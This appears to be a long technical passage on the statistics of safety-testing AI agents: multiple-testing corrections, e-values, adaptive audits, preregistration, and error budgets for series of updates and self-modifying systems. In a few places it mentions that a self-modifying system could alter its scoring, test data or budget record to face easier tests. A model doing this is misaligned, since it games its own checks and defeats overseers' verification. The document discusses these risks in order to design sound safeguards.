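| Language | Disclosures | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
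|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Spanish | 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| French | 2 | 0.0370 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| German | 2 | 0.0370 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Polish | 2 | 0.0370 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Turkish | 6 | 0.4952 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the first five languages pass at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni* correction tests each language at alpha divided by the number of tests, and only English passes. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, here the probability of launching in at least one unsafe language, at 5% or less. The guarantee holds however the tests are related, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual error probabilities.

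The *Holm* procedure gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with alpha divided by the number of tests remaining. English passes at 0.05/6 and Spanish at 0.05/5. French fails at 0.05/4, and the procedure stops there.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false conclusions among all conclusions drawn. Each p-value's limit is alpha times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The procedure finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, then passes that row and every row above it. Polish is within its limit, so French and German also pass, even though their p-values exceed their own limits. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related tests.

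If every language were unsafe, any launch would be an error, and all three methods would keep the chance of one at 5%. When safe and unsafe languages are mixed, Benjamini-Hochberg can allow a higher chance of error than the other two. Suppose ten of 20 languages are so safe that they always pass, and the other ten are exactly at the threshold. The chance of launching in at least one unsafe language is about 5% under Holm but can reach 24% under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the ten safe languages loosen the limits for the rest.

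In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026), who works on Spotify's system for testing product changes, argues for controlling the family-wise error rate when each false conclusion does specific damage. The false discovery rate suits large searches in which many real effects exist and a few errors among them do little harm. A launch decision therefore calls for the family-wise rate, because the agent's safety in English does not protect German customers, while the false discovery rate is suitable for a list of suspected faults that engineers will investigate.

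The choice between Bonferroni and Holm often matters less. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of whether language models treat combinations of personal attributes differently, the two flagged almost the same combinations. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted differences, but a much larger share of its flags were false. Schultzberg found that the share of product changes released was at most 4 to 5 percentage points higher with Holm than with Bonferroni, and prefers Bonferroni because it also gives a usable confidence interval for every measure. In the example, the correction raises the upper bound on the leak rate for English from 0.045% to 0.071%.

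### When every test must pass

The owner does not need to correct for multiple tests if the agent will be released only when it passes every one. Suppose there are ten categories of disclosure, each with its own threshold. An unsafe agent is at or above the threshold in at least one category, say bank details. It has to pass the bank-details test to be released, and it does so with probability at most alpha. Requiring it to pass the other nine tests as well cannot raise that probability. Statisticians call this the *intersection-union principle*.

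*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) sets out the method for products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. Berger proved that testing each standard at level alpha gives an overall level of at most alpha, whether or not the measurements are independent. A false pass is most likely when the fabric just fails one standard and easily meets all the others.

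Because of this worst case, the owner can't loosen the individual tests to compensate for having several. Suppose the owner runs two independent tests at 22% each instead of 5%. An agent exactly at the threshold in both categories would then pass both tests about 5% of the time, up from 0.25%, but an agent that leaks bank details at the threshold rate and never leaks anything else would pass 22% of the time. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug trials, rejects even a smaller loosening. When a drug must show an effect on all of several measures, the agency asks for no correction, but it does not accept raising alpha from 5% to 6% or 7% to recover lost power.

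The loss of power is considerable. The next table shows how often an agent would pass if it leaks once in 10,000 conversations in each of ten categories, assuming leaks are independent across categories.

| Disclosures allowed in each category | Test conversations | Passes one category | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 42% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 77% |
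| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 92% |

A team that needs no correction may therefore still need a larger test. The team can use the same 7,752 conversations for all ten categories if a grader checks each conversation for every kind of disclosure. Ten rates just under 1 in 1,000 could add up to almost 1 in 100, so a limit on total disclosures needs its own test.

Schultzberg reaches the same conclusion about *guardrails*, measures that a product change must not worsen. With ten guardrails and two success measures, either of which would justify a release, Schultzberg divides alpha by two rather than twelve. Part of Schultzberg's reasoning is that releasing a change is correct if it really improves a success measure, even when a guardrail test has wrongly passed. This argument does not apply to safety, because a refund tool that saves time but leaks bank details should not be released. Berger's proof supports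 leaving the guardrails uncorrected without this argument.

The principle covers only the joint decision. Suppose the agent is at the threshold in all ten categories, and the company publishes a list of the categories that passed. If the tests are independent, the list has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. A company that makes a separate claim about each category needs a correction, such as those Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for testing several dangerous capabilities at once.

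### When a correction hides harm

Teams also look for *regressions*, categories in which the modified version is worse than the incumbent, and block the release only if they find a significant one. The null hypothesis in these tests is that nothing has changed, so correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to block a harmful version. Suppose a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a regression in one category 80% of the time. If the team tests 20 categories and applies Bonferroni, it will detect the same regression only 37% of the time. Adding categories without regressions to the test plan would therefore make a harmful version more likely to pass.

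Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about experiments on how much AI systems help people do harm. Missing a system that enables a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so they call for lenient corrections and warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report raw and corrected p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals. The studies they list are often too small to detect real effects reliably, even without a correction. In a 2025 Anthropic study of planning for bioweapons acquisition, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

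The argument for keeping a correction is that false alarms also do harm. If nothing has changed in any of 20 categories, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Engineers who repeatedly investigate faults that don't exist may start to ignore the alarms.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models report false patterns when they search another model's behaviour. The patterns were mostly harmless, such as an image model drawing too many cats of one colour. The search methods they tested relied on the searching model's judgement instead of statistical tests, and at least 40% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers had no list of true patterns, so they estimated this share by trying to reproduce each finding with new queries. Adding a variant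 of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that stays valid however the findings are related brought the false share down to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Both sides have a point, and the owner can act on both by using separate rules for flagging possible regressions and for deciding whether to release. An uncorrected search is a reasonable way to choose which categories to examine more closely, provided the team confirms each suspected regression on new conversations. For the release decision, the owner should require the new version to pass a non-inferiority test in every category. This needs no correction for multiple testing because the version must pass all the tests.

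### Trying again and stopping at a good moment

Repeating a failed test has the same effect as testing many candidates. An agent exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten and a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14. These chances are the same whether the team blames each failure on a bad batch of prompts or makes a small repair that doesn't work. If the owner wants to allow a second attempt, the plan can limit the chance of passing such an agent to 2.5% per attempt, which raises the requirement to 3,688 clean conversations each time.

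Choices made after seeing the results can be as harmful as running extra tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, describes this problem, which statisticians call the *garden of forking paths*. When the data influence which measure, cutoff or subgroup someone reports, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported. Suppose the agent makes one disclosure in 2,995 conversations, and the owner finds a reason to discard that conversation as unrealistic. If the owner could always find such a reason, the rule in effect allows one disclosure, and its alpha is 20%.

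Stopping a test at a favourable moment is harder to notice. Extending the test once after a disclosure, from 2,995 conversations to 4,742, raises alpha to 7.6%. An owner who recalculates the 95% upper bound after every conversation, and releases the agent as soon as the bound falls below 1 in 1,000, gives the agent many more chances to pass. For an agent at the threshold, the chance of a false pass reaches about 12% by around 9,200 conversations and keeps growing. An owner who keeps testing without limit and continually checks an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

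### Evidence as a bet

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet. The owner starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent leaks in at least 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The owner can use the multipliers from the sequential probability ratio test, an early example of such a bet. Each clean conversation multiplies the owner's money by 0.9999/0.999, and each disclosure multiplies it by 0.1.

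The bet is fair if the agent leaks exactly once in 1,000 conversations, because the average multiplier is then

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

If the agent leaks more often, the owner loses money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the agent is safe. The next table shows one run in which the agent leaks once.

| Conversations so far | Disclosures so far | Owner's money |
|---|---|---|
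| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0 | $2.46 |
| 2,000 | 0 | $6.06 |
| 2,001 | 1 | $0.61 |
| 4,000 | 1 | $3.66 |
| 5,000 | 1 | $9.02 |
| 5,885 | 1 | $20.00 |

At $20, the owner can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the agent is unsafe. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and stops at $20 can reach $20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the gambler would profit on average. This limit, called Ville's inequality, covers the chance of reaching $20 at any point in the run, so the owner can check the total after every conversation. An owner whose testing budget runs out at conversation 5,000 with the bet at $9 can report an e-value of 9 and continue the same run later.

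The owner can also change the bet along the way, for example by betting on a lower leak rate after a run of clean conversations. The guarantee still holds as long as the owner sets each bet before seeing the next result. But the owner can't abandon a losing run and start again with a new dollar, because that gives the agent another chance to pass.

This flexibility adds about 330 conversations to the test of an agent with no disclosures. Converting an ordinary p-value into an e-value can add far more. Madras and colleagues use a family of conversion formulas, one of which divides 0.5 by the square root of the p-value. With this formula, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625.

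E-values also suit searches in which one finding leads to the next. In the correction that Madras and colleagues applied, a searcher with 20 hypotheses and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate needs an e-value of at least 200 to report a single finding. Reporting five requires an e-value of at least 40 for each. The searcher must normally fix the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand, and setting it too high reduces statistical power. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, but in its standard form the searching model receives only a coarse summary of the evidence when it chooses what to test next.

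### Audits that choose their cases along the way

Labelling an AI system's answers is often slow, so many testers examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one in light of the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a tester, whom they call the auditor, can legitimately conclude. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which the system scores below a set standard. Their method tests two null hypotheses:

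- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a fixed budget of cases, and that every group it chooses from then on will fall below the standard. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor places a bet on each case. Suppose the standard is 85% correct answers, and the auditor bets that the system gets only 65% right in some group. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would turn $1 into about $30, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the system meets the standard at the 5% significance level. The auditor can switch to another group at any time and keep the accumulated money.

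Passing the audit takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test has at most probability alpha of passing a system before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in the remaining cases. Betting against the auditor's null hypothesis therefore starts only after the budget runs out. The two tests can run side by side without a correction because their null hypotheses can't both be true.

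A passed audit is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor is good at finding failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the budget grows without limit and the strategy is certain to home in on a failure mode whenever there is one, rejecting the auditor's null amounts to showing that no failure mode exists. In their first experiment, they used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a system that did badly in chemistry, with a standard of 85% and at most 250 labels. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system. Auditors who learned from each answer found the fault much more often, and did best when they could also adjust the size of their bets and allow for a slow start. An auditor who knew in advance where the fault was got the fastest results, with 15 to 25 labels. When there was no fault, none of the methods reported one.

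The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An auditor given no information about these differences gradually concentrated on the weaker categories. Among the auditors without prior information, the same betting method again needed the fewest labels to find the failure.

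The auditor may choose any group that is large enough, but must then draw a case from that group as it occurs in real use. If the auditor writes the cases instead, the result applies only to cases of that kind, and a failure may belong to a group too small to count as a failure mode.

Cases chosen because they look risky also can't be used directly to estimate the system's average failure rate. Suppose the support agent leaks in 4% of requests to merge accounts, which make up 1 conversation in 200, and never leaks elsewhere. An auditor who soon concentrates on merge requests will see a leak rate close to 4%, although the rate across all conversations is 0.02%. Importance sampling could correct for this if the auditor had recorded the probability of choosing each case, but an auditor who picks cases on a hunch doesn't know those probabilities.

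Adaptive auditing is therefore much better at finding faults than at clearing the agent. If the auditor bets that some group leaks once in 100 conversations, two disclosures among the first 179 are enough to reject the claim that every sizeable group has a leak rate below 1 in 1,000. Clearing the agent at that threshold would take more than 3,000 clean conversations after the budget runs out, and the result would apply only to the groups this auditor chose.

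### What to fix and disclose before testing

Most of these problems disappear if the owner *preregisters* the test, that is, records a dated plan before collecting any results. The plan for a release that depends on ten categories of disclosure might contain the following.

| Decision to fix | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Version under test | Model, prompt, tools and settings, each with a version number |
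| Harms and thresholds | Ten categories of disclosure, each below 1 in 1,000 |
| Release rule | The agent must pass in all ten |
| Alpha and sample size | 5% in each category, with 7,752 conversations and at most three disclosures per category |
| Candidates | One, chosen on separate screening conversations |
| Scoring and exclusions | A named grader, with a person reading every flag; a conversation that times out counts as a disclosure |
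| Stopping and repeats | No early stopping and no second attempt |

The plan should also state which subgroups and languages count towards the decision. The team can explore others, as long as it doesn't use them to justify the release. The FDA treats exploratory measures in drug trials the same way and doesn't require correction for multiple testing on them. It also says that researchers should not change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug and have begun the analysis. Similarly, the owner of an AI system should not change the plan after first seeing the scores.

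After the test, the owner should disclose how many candidates the team screened, every attempt (including abandoned ones), and the results in all ten categories. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* asks researchers to disclose the same, including unfavourable configurations. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell a version that passed its only test from one that passed on the twentieth try.

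Some plans are too dangerous to publish because they describe how to test whether an AI system will help with weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep these plans in restricted-access repositories and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. A company testing a support agent needs a much simpler process, such as giving a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the team, who then compares it with the final report.

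## Approving a long series of modifications

A dated plan protects a single release, but a company that changes its agent every week makes about 50 release decisions a year. If all 50 versions leak in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000 and the company tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. On average, two or three of the 50 unsafe versions would reach customers. Even if only five are unsafe, the chance of releasing at least one of them is 23%.

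### Decline without a wrong test result

A series of releases can make the agent unsafe even if every test result is correct. Suppose the original agent makes 200 disclosures a month, the non-inferiority margin is still 100, and each new version makes 90 more disclosures a month than the one before. Every new version is within the margin and is correctly approved, but the ninth makes 1,010 disclosures a month, which is over the threshold.

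Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when they compare each new drug with the latest approved one, which may be slightly worse than its predecessor. Feng and colleagues, who study updates to medical software, consider the risk greater for software because developers can release changes quickly and can see earlier results when they design the next change. Losses can add up in the same way when AI agents revise their own software. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most an agent can lose on its earlier tasks as the sum of the losses allowed at each later update.

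Testing every version against the threshold of 1 in 1,000 would stop the decline eventually, but only after disclosures had risen almost fivefold. The owner can stop it sooner by comparing each version with the original agent, but this doesn't protect later improvements. If an early update cuts disclosures from 200 a month to 50, a later version could make 299 and still be within the margin of the original. The owner can prevent this by comparing each new version with every version approved so far, so that no later version could make 150 disclosures a month or more.

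### Approval policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies for a medical classifier whose developer proposes a new model at each time step. They judged models by sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 percentage points on each. They counted an approval as a *bad approval* if the model was unacceptable compared with at least one model approved earlier, which covers both bio-creep and ordinary test errors.

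Two of the policies limit bad approvals. One limits their expected number within a moving window of time. The other limits the ratio of bad approvals to *benchmarks*, which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. If the ratio counted all approvals instead of only benchmarks, a developer could improve it by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

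The next table covers two scenarios. In the first, each proposed model is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. In the second, the proposed models improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The figure for bad approvals is the highest average number in any window.

| Policy | Requirement for a new model | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
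|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable against the latest approved model | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable against the first model | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Limited count | Acceptable against every approved model, within an error budget | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 79.9% |
| Limited ratio | The same, but new benchmarks add to the budget | 0.00 | 77.7% | 0.00 | 79.9% |
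| Fixed | No new models allowed | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% |

When model performance declined steadily, the policy that compares each model only with its predecessor lost about 7 points on both measures, although each approval was supposed to lose at most 5 on either. When performance rose and fell, that policy did best, and the policy that compares each model with the first did badly because the first model was weak and easy to match. The two policies with error limits did well in both scenarios. When every proposal was a large improvement, however, their sensitivity averaged about 75% to 76% over time, compared with 77% for the policy that looks only at the predecessor and 79% for approving everything.

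Those results come from 50 simulated runs of each scenario, and the limits were fairly loose. The policies allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of about 15 time steps, after which the budget became available again. With weekly updates, that would permit about 0.65 bad approvals a year, indefinitely. An infinite window would prevent this, but the budget could then only shrink, and the tests would become so strict that few good updates could pass. Statisticians call this exhaustion of the budget *alpha-death*. Feng and colleagues see no fully automatic way to combine permanent error control with fast approval of good updates. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Their guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same.

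### An error budget for the whole series

An owner who wants a lifetime guarantee can fix delta, the largest acceptable probability of ever releasing an unsafe version, and divide it among the tests. Let alpha_k be the significance level of the kth test. Each test must be *conditionally valid*, meaning that an unsafe kth version passes with probability at most alpha_k, whatever happened in earlier tests. The probability that the kth version is unsafe and passes is then at most alpha_k. As with the Bonferroni correction, the probability of ever releasing an unsafe version is at most delta if the levels sum to at most delta.

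Engineers can use every earlier result to design the next version, and the owner doesn't need to know how many versions there will be. One suitable rule is

alpha_k = delta / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K levels add up to delta × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than delta. With delta at 5% and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the tests grow as follows.

| Attempt | Significance level | Clean conversations needed | Chance of passing if the version leaks once in 10,000 |
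|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,786 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 6,394 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,693 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.0020% | 10,835 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,210 | 29% |

The hundredth test is only 3.3 times the size of the first, because the number of conversations needed grows with the logarithm of the attempt number. Fifty attempts take about 450,000 clean conversations in total. An owner who knows in advance that there will be 50 attempts can give each one an alpha of 0.1%, which takes 6,905 conversations per attempt, or about 345,000 for all 50. The betting test from the previous section also works, but the winnings needed to pass rise from $40 at the first attempt to $2,200 at the tenth.

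The count of modifications tested must include failed and abandoned attempts as well as releases. Starting a fresh error budget also weakens the guarantee. An owner who allows a 5% chance of a false pass each year accepts a chance of up to 40% of at least one false pass in ten years.

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of error budget. Wei and colleagues divide the allowed error evenly among a fixed number of comparisons and use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score with known limits. Suppose the owner adapts this method to show, in each of 50 rounds, that the new version adds fewer than 1 disclosure per 10,000 conversations. Each round would need about 1.4 billion conversations, even if the two versions behaved identically. A test designed for rare events would need about 69,000 pairs of conversations per round, provided the two versions never disagreed.

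### Machines that must prove their own improvements

Wu and colleagues build the lifetime guarantee into a procedure for AI systems that modify themselves. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after it has found a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from data, so a statistical Gödel machine relies on test evidence:

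1. The system proposes modifications and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate. The testing software freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The testing software opens a numbered attempt and records its alpha as spent before anyone sees a result.
4. It compares the two versions on new test cases and installs the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.
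5. It records the result, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is then in use.

The system must not be able to change the scoring, the test data or the record of the budget. Otherwise it could reset the attempt number to one and face the easiest test every time. Under these conditions, Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever adopting a modification that fails to improve the score is at most delta. If the score and the test population stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − delta each version is strictly better than the last, so bio-creep does not occur on that score.

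This guarantee covers improvement on a declared score, which is not the same as safety. If the owner scores the support agent on the share of requests it resolves, each adopted version could resolve more requests but leak more data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. Using the leak rate as the score would make every approval a superiority test, which doesn't suit changes like the refund tool. It makes more sense to keep the budget but apply it to threshold and non-inferiority tests.

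The main experiment tested modifications to a program on a small numerical problem, approximating the integrals of 36 functions. Each modification changed how finely the program divided each integral, and the score was the share of functions whose integrals it approximated accurately enough. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed modifications under each of several rules for adopting them.

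| Adoption rule | Series with at least one false adoption | Final score | Paired evaluations per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight cases only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with a lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The lifetime budget eliminated the observed false adoptions but required about 8.9 times as much testing as screening alone. Confirming each candidate at the ordinary 5% level did equally well with slightly less testing. The experiment is therefore good evidence for running a proper confirmation test, but it doesn't show that dividing the error over the series adds anything. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone made no false adoptions, and the budgeted rule required about three times as much testing for the same final score.

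In a second set of simulations, which used artificial gains and losses, the budget reduced false adoptions to between 0.15% and 0.20% of series, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with 5% tests. Nearly all the difference came from modifications that had no effect, and harmful adoptions were extremely rare under both rules. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was small, it accepted 0.32 improvements per series, compared with 1.30 for the 5% rule.

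Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on a real learning system, a small image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three variants at different learning rates, picked the best on development data and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images.

In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the software adopted the candidate. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405, so it kept the incumbent. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 points. The run shows that the procedure can work in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate its long-run error rate. An ordinary 5% test would also have turned down the second candidate.

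### Can a strict gate keep accepting improvements?

The budget makes each later test harder to pass. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept improvements indefinitely. Let f_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth modification if it is unsafe, and t_n the probability if it is safe. To meet both goals, the sum of f_n must be finite and the sum of t_n must be infinite. If the sum of t_n is finite, the gate will almost certainly stop accepting modifications at some point.

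Scrivens considers gates that classify modifications by measured features, such as properties of the new weights. If safe and unsafe modifications overlap on these features, the gate can reduce f_n only by also turning away safe modifications. In mathematical terms,

t_n ≤ C × f_n^b

where b is below 1 and C depends on how different the two groups are. Suppose f_n falls in proportion to 1/n^p, with p above 1, as it does in the budget above. Under a condition on how much the two groups overlap, b can be large enough for the right-hand side to have a finite sum. The gate then accepts only a finite number of improvements on average.

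This limit can matter after only a few dozen modifications. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe modifications follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 5% of unsafe modifications can then accept at most 26% of safe ones, and a gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe modifications can accept at most 1.8% of safe ones. A 5% budget spread evenly over 50 modifications allows 0.1% each, so the gate would accept fewer than one modification on average, even if all 50 were safe. Scrivens calculates that, with a total budget of 1, such a gate could accept at most 87 of a million safe modifications. That budget is generous, since it allows one false acceptance on average if every modification is unsafe.

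The infinite version of the result has an exception for budgets that fall more slowly, such as those proportional to 1/(n ln² n). These also have a finite sum, and Scrivens concedes that the best possible gate could then meet both conditions. Scrivens considers the faster budgets the ones that matter in practice, but an owner could just as easily use a slower one. The finite calculation is more useful because it applies to any budget.

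Scrivens's solution is to replace classification with proof. If someone has verified one version with a safety margin m, and a change of size s in the weights can alter the system's behaviour by at most L × s, then every version within a distance of m/L from the verified one is safe. The gate only has to measure this distance, and it never accepts an unsafe version as long as m and L are right. It can accept any number of modifications, but every resulting version must stay within m/L of the verified one until someone verifies a new version.

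A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested 18 classifier gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 weights. All 18 failed the two conditions. One had an average false acceptance rate of 37%, and another became so strict that it rejected everything after the 42nd step. A gate whose false acceptance rate stays constant fails the first condition by definition, so these failures add little support to the theorem. The distance gate accepted all 500 small modifications in its test, and none was unsafe.

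The evidence for language models is much weaker. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted a version as safe if it had not become much worse at predicting text. All 50 versions inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it, and L was an estimate, not a proven limit. To use this method, the owner of the support agent would need a proven limit on how much a change in the weights can raise the leak rate. The method also would not cover the refund tool, which does not change the weights.

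### More evidence at each step

The owner can get around Scrivens's limit more simply by making the tests longer. If every test had the 3,688 conversations of the first attempt, no later version could pass. An agent at the threshold would complete that many without a disclosure 2.5% of the time, and the second attempt allows only a 0.83% chance of passing such an agent. The growing tests in the table avoid this problem. The owner can also stop power from falling by making a test longer and allowing a few disclosures. At the tenth attempt, a test of about 14,050 conversations that allows up to three disclosures passes a version that leaks once in 10,000 conversations about 95% of the time. At the hundredth attempt, a test of about 21,500 conversations that allows up to four disclosures passes the same version 93% of the time.

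The total risk stays below 5%, and the owner can accept any number of versions if the engineers keep producing good ones. This doesn't contradict Scrivens's theorem, which assumes a limit on how well the available information separates safe modifications from unsafe ones. In the bell-curve example, averaging 16 independent measurements moves the curves from one standard deviation apart to four. A gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe modifications can then accept 82% of safe ones. In the formula, a longer test makes C larger, which can offset the fall in f_n.

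Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for repeated tests that use a bounded amount of evidence, and they note that it may not apply if a procedure collects more. In one of their calculations, a test limited to 512 observations detected a certain small gain 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test of that size would have detected the gain only 14.6% of the time at the stricter level.

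More data helps only if the overlap comes from chance variation in the results. If a gate uses fixed features that safe and unsafe versions share to assess modifications, measuring those features again adds no information. Longer tests are also impractical for versions close to the threshold. At the tenth attempt, an agent that leaks once in 1,100 conversations would need a test of roughly two million conversations to have an 80% chance of passing.

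### When the remaining gains are small

A system that has to improve with every modification eventually runs into this last problem, because the remaining gains shrink as it gets better. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for agents that rewrite their own *harness*, which is the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Such agents usually learn from tasks they have failed, and a change that fixes those tasks may make the agent fail others.

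Their validation rule accepts a candidate only if it gains enough on tasks the current agent fails and its average performance on tasks the agent already handles changes by no more than a set amount in either direction. The required gain must exceed the largest loss this allows, plus measurement error. Over a series of updates, they add up the error probabilities of the individual steps, as in the lifetime budget. With probability at least one minus that total, the agent's overall improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each adoption.

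The rule creates a ceiling on improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 5 percentage points on those tasks. Fixing every failure would gain a candidate 5 points overall, but the rule deducts the whole permitted change as a possible loss, which is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points. That leaves 0.25 points to cover measurement error, so hardly any improvement could pass, even one that harmed nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that deducts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the full allowance, which lets some improvements above the ceiling pass.

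Cai and colleagues prove that, under any rule, the expected number of test runs must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect one. Their own method needs a number of runs that grows roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. If the owner only needs each version to stay below a fixed threshold, the number of runs can grow logarithmically, as long as good versions stay well below that threshold.

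In an experiment on data-science programming problems, three methods of generating modifications produced 288 candidates. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates from each method met the target for improvement and stability, judged by average results. The validation rule, which used 48 tasks at a time, passed only two of the 288. Some of the rejected candidates may have met the target by luck, since the averages came from three runs per task. But further runs confirmed that at least one of them was a real improvement on the audit tasks. It was rejected because validation had too little data. Its estimated gain from failed tasks in validation was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

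### Using the same test again

The lifetime guarantee assumes that each version is tested on new conversations. Teams often reuse old ones to save work, and this can invalidate a test even if nobody cheats. Suppose that the agent has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a leak in one conversation in a million, so that its harm rate is 1 in 1,000. A test of 3,000 conversations will reveal about three of the faults. If the engineers repair those three, the agent will pass the same test with no leaks, although its harm rate has fallen only from 1,000 in a million to 997 in a million.

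The repaired agent passes because the engineers used the test results to design it. Wei and colleagues warn that neither keeping the test set secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes the agent's dependence on those results. They call for fresh, independent tasks or statistical methods that remain valid when tasks are reused. They say that some recent systems that evolve their own harness check new candidates on tasks they have already used, and that those checks lack the independence the guarantee requires.

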